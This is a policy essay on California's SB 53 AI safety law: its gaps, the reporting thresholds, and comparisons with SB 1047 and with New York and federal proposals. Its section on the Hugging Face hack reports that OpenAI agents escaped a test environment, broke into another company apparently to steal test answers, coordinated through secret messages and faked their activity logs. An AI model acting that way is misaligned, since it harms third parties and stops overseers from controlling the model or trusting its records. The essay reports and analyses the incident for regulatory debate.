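California's SB 53 fines companies that fail to publish a required document, mislead the public about catastrophic risk, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. If a company does none of these things and its model still causes a disaster, SB 53 imposes no fine, although other laws may. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* overstates the law when it says that California will fine companies that contribute to the deaths of more than 50 people.

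A company can also change what the law requires of it by rewriting its framework. Suppose it promises in the framework that outsiders will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If it skips a test, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. But if it first adds "where practical" to the promise and has a practical reason to skip the test, it complies. A competitor that never promised outside tests also complies without them. Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. If a company removes such a commitment from its legal framework, California can no longer enforce it.

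This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company with a demanding framework has more ways to break the law than one with an undemanding framework, even if it is much safer.

The statute puts some limits on this:

- The framework must say how the company approaches ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them.
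- After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. Nobody has to approve either one.
- The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. There is an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The limits make a weaker framework visible but do not prevent a company from adopting one. The company has 30 days after the change to explain it, so it could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. An attentive reader might notice earlier, because the company would have to publish a report on the model by the release date, including the steps it took under the framework.

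SB 1047 also let companies rewrite their safety plans. But the ban stayed the same whatever the plan said, and a court could count it against a company if its plan was worse than those of comparable developers.

Even so, under SB 53, a company that ignores its published framework now risks a fine as well as criticism. The state can enforce a promise for as long as the company keeps it in the framework.

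### The Hugging Face hack

The law took effect in January 2026, and its first big test came that summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

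OpenAI disclosed the hack itself. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for one. SB 53 requires a report in four situations:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
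3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The hack injured nobody, which rules out the first and third, and it was far too small for the second. The fourth is harder to rule out because the agents faked their logs. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but this was a test of hacking. The main remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree with the state's answer.

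The July version of SB 53 did not include the condition about increased risk, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the hack. Legislators created this gap during the last two months of work on the replacement, so it did not come from the veto.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, since the bill treated unrequested autonomous behaviour and critical failures of technical controls as reportable if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But reporting the attack within 72 hours would not have stopped it, and neither would the bill's ban, which exempted reasonable testing. The bill's duties to secure models and take reasonable care before training would have been more relevant.

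OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. It wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Its proposal would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face hack so closely that a different kind of failure could again fall outside the law.

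### What outsiders can tell about compliance

Companies must publish their frameworks and model reports. But incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the state, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". By September, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, but Mission Local reported no fine.

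Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the reporting rules. The Office of Emergency Services says the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible for an ordinary data breach, but when a company's own models break into another company, the incident is close to the loss of control that legislators gave as a reason for the law.

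### Was the smaller law better?

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and lets legislators base rules on demonstrated risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, similarly argues that companies have much of the expertise and that rules written too early may entrench policies that don't work. SB 53 produces evidence for better rules later, and it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The group is not entirely neutral, since it includes Cuéllar, who helped lead the experts behind the law.

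The best reason to prefer SB 53 to SB 1047 is that nobody knows how to measure an "unreasonable risk". METR's researchers saw Anthropic's private data and still could not say confidently whether its models had crossed a threshold. A court would have had even more trouble, and companies would have had to guess what it would decide. SB 1047's ban might have delayed safe models or had no effect.

Supporters of SB 1047 reply that California lost time by waiting. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said that California could have begun setting up mandatory audits and could have required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control.

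The argument about measurement does not apply to audits, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without deciding how much risk is reasonable. Newsom's stated reasons for the veto did not count against audits either, and his own experts wanted outside assessment. The shortage of auditors was a good reason to delay the requirement until 2030, but not to remove it.

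The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows what an audit might have added. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The investigators agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had a legal right to the unredacted material needed for the audit and a duty to assess the company's internal controls.

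I would therefore count the audits as a clearer loss than the ban.

Ziosi and the other writers, who support the law, also want California to strengthen outside assessment and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. They add that the state must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

### What came back in New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act initially restored several of the missing parts. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 included yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, according to the Assembly committee. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The changes kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*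 (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) proposed audits again, this time in Congress, by introducing the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the bill came from a longer draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

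*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, compares the three major proposals that existed by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

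| Proposal | What it adds | Closest part of SB 1047 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | The ban |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | The ban, in a stricter form |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Audits and damages |

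Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter than SB 1047 because it would require a developer to persuade the government before releasing a model. SB 1047 would have let the developer release a model it considered safe enough and defend that decision later. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which SB 1047 did not, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Congress had not passed any of the three bills by 4 December 2026.
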